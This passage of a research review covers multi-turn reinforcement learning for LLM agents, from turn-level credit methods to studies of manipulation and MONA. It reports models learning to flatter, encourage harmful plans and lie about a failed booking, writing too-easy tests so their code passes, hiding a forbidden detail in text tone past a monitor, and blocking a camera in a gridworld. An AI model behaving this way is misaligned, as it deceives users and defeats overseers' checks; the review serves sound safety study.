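The order of the updates matters because the later turns determine what an earlier one is worth. Suppose a model asks a question, then uses the answer well half the time and earns 1, and otherwise earns 0. The average reward over all attempts, including those without a question, is 0.6. The question's average advantage is then 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1, so training would discourage it. If the update to the last turn first raises the chance of using the answer well from 50% to 75%, the ratios of new to old probability are 1.5 for using it well and 0.5 for not. Weighted by these ratios, the question's average advantage becomes 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so training encourages it. Actual updates are much smaller, but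 each turn is still judged by what the improved model would do afterwards.

Hu and colleagues trained two models with 14 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, and on the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, which tests the use of software functions. Episodes had at most ten steps. The table gives the average score over four attempts at each task, in percent:

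| | Qwen3, AppWorld | Qwen3, BFCL | Qwen2.5, AppWorld | Qwen2.5, BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.2 | 40.3 | 4.8 | 25.5 |
| PPO | 35.1 | 43.8 | 40.8 | 44.8 |
| GRPO | 40.4 | 44.5 | 35.5 | 46.3 |
| GSPO | 32.9 | 45.8 | 24.1 | 50.8 |
| SeeUPO | 63.6 | 58.0 | 50.9 | 55.3 |

GRPO and GSPO collapsed during training with Qwen2.5 on AppWorld, while SeeUPO remained stable. SeeUPO took about 1.5 times as long per training step as the other methods, but needed half as many processors as PPO.

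SeeUPO's gains are large, but its convergence proof may not explain them. Updating Qwen3 from the first turn to the last still gave a score of 56.1 on AppWorld, far above the other algorithms, while a random order gave 33.3. Without rescaling the advantages, SeeUPO scored 39.9, slightly below GRPO. Rescaling within each group, which breaks the guarantee, gave 62.4, almost the same as the version that preserves it. The proof also assumes a separate policy for each turn, but a language model uses the same parameters throughout, so an update to the last turn can change the first.

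### Credit for each turn

Many other methods are designed to find the turns that affected the outcome. *TRACE* (2026) places the boundaries at tool calls, because each call changes the information the agent has.

Some methods, such as GiGPO, group similar states from different attempts and compare the actions taken there. If five attempts reach the same web page and only those that open a certain link succeed, opening the link gets the credit. A state with no match can't be compared this way, so *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) replaces fixed groups with weights based on similarity in meaning. It improved results consistently, but the tests mainly used models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

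*TreeHCA* (2026) instead branches from intermediate points and credits each turn according to how its continuations end. This resembles restarting from an unfinished response, but resetting an agent's environment can be much harder than copying text. A system can restore a simulated app to an earlier state, but a real user will still remember the last message.

Critics have also returned. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes Turn-PPO, which treats each response and the feedback to it as one large action, and SWEET-RL, whose critic receives information that the policy does not. *VETTA* (2026) trains one small critic to estimate values for turns and tokens. It shifts the token advantages within each response so that they average zero, then adds the turn's advantage to each. If a turn has an advantage of 0.2 and its three tokens have advantages of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, the shifted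 values are 0.2, 0 and −0.2, and the final values are 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Their average is still 0.2, so tokens can get different credit without changing the turn's overall advantage.

A separately trained critic may not always be necessary. *From Reasoning to Agentic* reports that a method called ITPO did about as well without one in tutoring and recommendation tasks, using implicit credit for each turn and much less computation.

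Intermediate rewards are the third tool from long-horizon control to come back into use. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes search agents that earn a reward at the end of each search round as well as for the final answer. Another method, MT-GRPO, credits early turns for both their own quality and the outcome, and later turns mainly for the outcome. If no program can check a turn, a language model can judge it.

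Like carelessly chosen token rewards, such rewards can change the goal. In the script example, if each question earned 0.6 and a solution earned 1, a model that asked one question and then solved the problem would earn 1.6. A model that asked three questions and never tried a fix would earn 1.8.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that most evaluations of such methods still measure only whether the whole task succeeded. A higher success rate does not show that an algorithm credited the right turns.

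### Training on what the user does next

Credit for earlier turns also changes which behavior training reinforces. If the reward arrives at the end of a response, nothing the user does later affects the update, so a response gets no extra reward for making the user easier to please in later turns. If the reward covers the whole conversation, the update strengthens any early response that tends to precede good ratings, whether it helped the user or changed what the user wanted, believed or did.

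In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. The training algorithm, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), learns from ratings of single conversations instead of comparisons between pairs.

| Task | Turns | What the model learned |
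|---|---|---|
| Discussing a personal problem | 1 | To encourage harmful plans when the user wanted encouragement |
| Answering political questions | 1 | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | 2 | To say that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advising on a risky action | 2 | To leave out the dangers so that the user would go ahead |

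The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model had already been through safety training. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned it.

The advice task shows the long-term incentive most clearly. Simulated users who took the risky action had a good experience and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model gained by changing their behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, but argue that a few users may react this way and that a model can learn to find them. In the conversations about personal problems, they made only 2% of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behaved normally with the others. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity hardly changed.

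Two attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful worked better on some tasks. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about the booking but learned to steer the user away from making one.

These experiments do not show that a longer horizon makes manipulation worse. Half the tasks had only one turn, so a single rating was enough to teach flattery. The researchers also tried episodes of up to ten steps, and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps, but training was unstable. They expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods for long tasks improve.

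### Approval for one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to get useful long-term behaviour without rewarding the model for later results. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, the agent maximises only

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{I} + r^{A}.$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The discount factor between steps is effectively 0, so all the planning must come from the overseer.

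In the script example, a well-informed overseer gives the first guess 0.25 for its chance of working immediately and 0.5 for the chance that a later attempt works, for a total of 0.75. The question gets 0 now and 1 for the future, so training favours the question. But if the overseer thinks the question leads to a solution only 60% of the time, training favours the guess.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence its current state, immediate reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has an incentive to influence all of them.

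The Google DeepMind team compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. Both methods used the same rewards.

In the programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received one reward if the tests were correct and another if the program passed them. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but far too easy, followed by poor programs that passed them. The model trained with MONA received a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both models tried easy tests during training, but only ordinary training rewarded the test-writing step for making the next step easier.

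In a second task, the model had to rewrite an application without a certain personal detail, then accept or reject the application using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that knowing the detail always led to the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass the detail on through the tone of the rewritten text, which the monitor did not detect. With MONA, the model did not learn to do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the detail.

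The third task took place on a small grid, where an agent earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees this. An agent that plans far enough ahead puts one block in front of the camera and then pushes both into the hole. With accurate approval, the MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to plan over more steps to do well, which also made it more likely to block the camera.

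This suggests a compromise in which the agent plans over a limited number of steps and the overseer judges the resulting situation. The right number of steps depends on how good the approval is and how many steps a harmful strategy takes.

### What the overseer can and cannot see

MONA only removes the incentive for strategies that need several steps. If people like flattery, a single flattering response still earns approval, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy. In the programming task, the model could also cheat in one step by writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge, but a very capable agent might do serious harm even in a small step.

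One reply is to show overseers the consequences before they give feedback. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, ratings given after the outcome produced a much more honest assistant than immediate ratings did. Farquhar and colleagues warn that such feedback can bring back multi-step strategies. They tested this on the application task by basing approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary, and the trained model soon learned to pass the hidden detail to the copy. Waiting for the outcome therefore helps against flattery, but it can reward hidden strategies that feedback in advance would not.

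Better forecasts do not fully resolve this conflict. Suppose an overseer uses a prediction market to estimate how well an application will do. Traders might notice the hidden detail, correctly predict a good result and raise the price. The overseer would then approve the summary without understanding why it works. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safer for overseers to reward only actions whose benefits they can understand themselves.

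That restriction can rule out good strategies. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to experts but later turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. In Go, the final result is a reliable reward, so ordinary training is the better choice. When the final reward is unreliable, a surprising strategy may be brilliant or may only exploit a fault in the reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore see MONA as trading some performance for safety. They advised against using it on the systems of January 2025, which they considered too weak to justify the loss in performance.

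Removing an incentive also does not guarantee good behaviour. A model may have learned to plan ahead in earlier training, and may use that ability to pursue goals that its current training does not reward.
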